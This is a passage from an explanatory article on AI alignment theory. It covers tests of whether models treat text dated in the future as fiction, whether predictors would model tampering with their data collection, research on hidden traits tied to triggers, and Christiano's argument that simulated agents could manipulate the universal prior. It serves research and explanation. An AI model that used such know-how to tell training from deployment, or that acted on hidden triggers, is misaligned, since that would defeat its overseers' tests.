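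Hubinger and colleagues checked this informally on models from the GPT-3.5 family. One model often labeled newspaper excerpts inauthentic when they were dated after 2022, even if it accepted the same excerpts with earlier dates. But it could reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100, and it accepted a story about snow in New York in July. They consider this only weak evidence that the model treats text about the future as fiction. They suggest training on documents in chronological order, so that the model always predicts later text from earlier text, or labeling every document with its true date and address. Either method would supply the contrast that ordinary training data lack.

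A model of the exact collection process isn't obviously simple, which is one objection to expecting a predictor to learn it. It would have to cover the crawling software, the filters, and the mistakes in both. The crossover formula partly answers this objection. If describing a filter takes 10,000 bits and saves a billionth of a bit per token, the savings match the length of the description after 10 trillion tokens, so a predictor trained on a very large dataset could benefit from learning many such details. But this applies only to details that affect the training text. What the process would do if someone tampered with it has no effect on that text, so describing it saves no bits, however large the dataset. A rough notion of a normal camera might be the shorter description, or a physical account of the signal might already cover tampering. Which one the predictor favors depends on its prior,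 which nobody has measured for this case.

The tampering argument remains a thought experiment. The closest experiments on real models studied markers of a document's source. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' models relied more on definitions with a reliable tag, and Clarke and colleagues' models tied a hidden trait to a user's name. Networks can thus learn features of how data were produced when those features vary within the data. Neither experiment shows how a model would extend what it learned about the collection process to a kind of interference absent from its training data.

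### Agents in the universal prior

In 2016, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described how the universal prior, which favors data sources with short programs, might be manipulated. One program for a stream of data might simulate our universe and then specify where in it to read the data. Another might simulate a different universe, in which intelligent beings evolve and realize that someone elsewhere is making decisions with the universal prior. They could work out what data that person would see and make their own universe's output match it. Then, at a moment that mattered to them, they could output something else to influence the decision.

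Until that moment, both programs fit the data perfectly, so only their lengths affect their weights. Suppose describing our physics takes 1,000 bits and locating the data takes another 300, while describing the other universe takes 1,050 bits and locating its output takes another 200. The second program is 50 bits shorter, so it has about 10¹⁵ times the weight. The argument depends on the beings finding the important data by reasoning, so that the program doesn't have to specify where that data is.

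These numbers are invented, and different ones could reverse the result. The beings would have to guess which programming language the prior uses and which of many possible data streams to imitate. If they divided their efforts evenly among a trillion streams, each stream would get a trillionth of the weight, a penalty of 40 bits. The usual bound on a mixture's log loss also limits the extra loss they can cause to 1,300 bits, the length of the ordinary program. That limit would still allow one very harmful error.

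Experiments can't settle the dispute directly, because no computer can run the universal prior. A prior that also penalized running time would penalize programs that simulate a whole universe, but it would penalize the ordinary program too. The argument matters for trained networks only if their preference for simplicity extends to programs that simulate a universe. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) treats as open both whether that preference covers all short programs and what it would mean for the optimizers used in practice.
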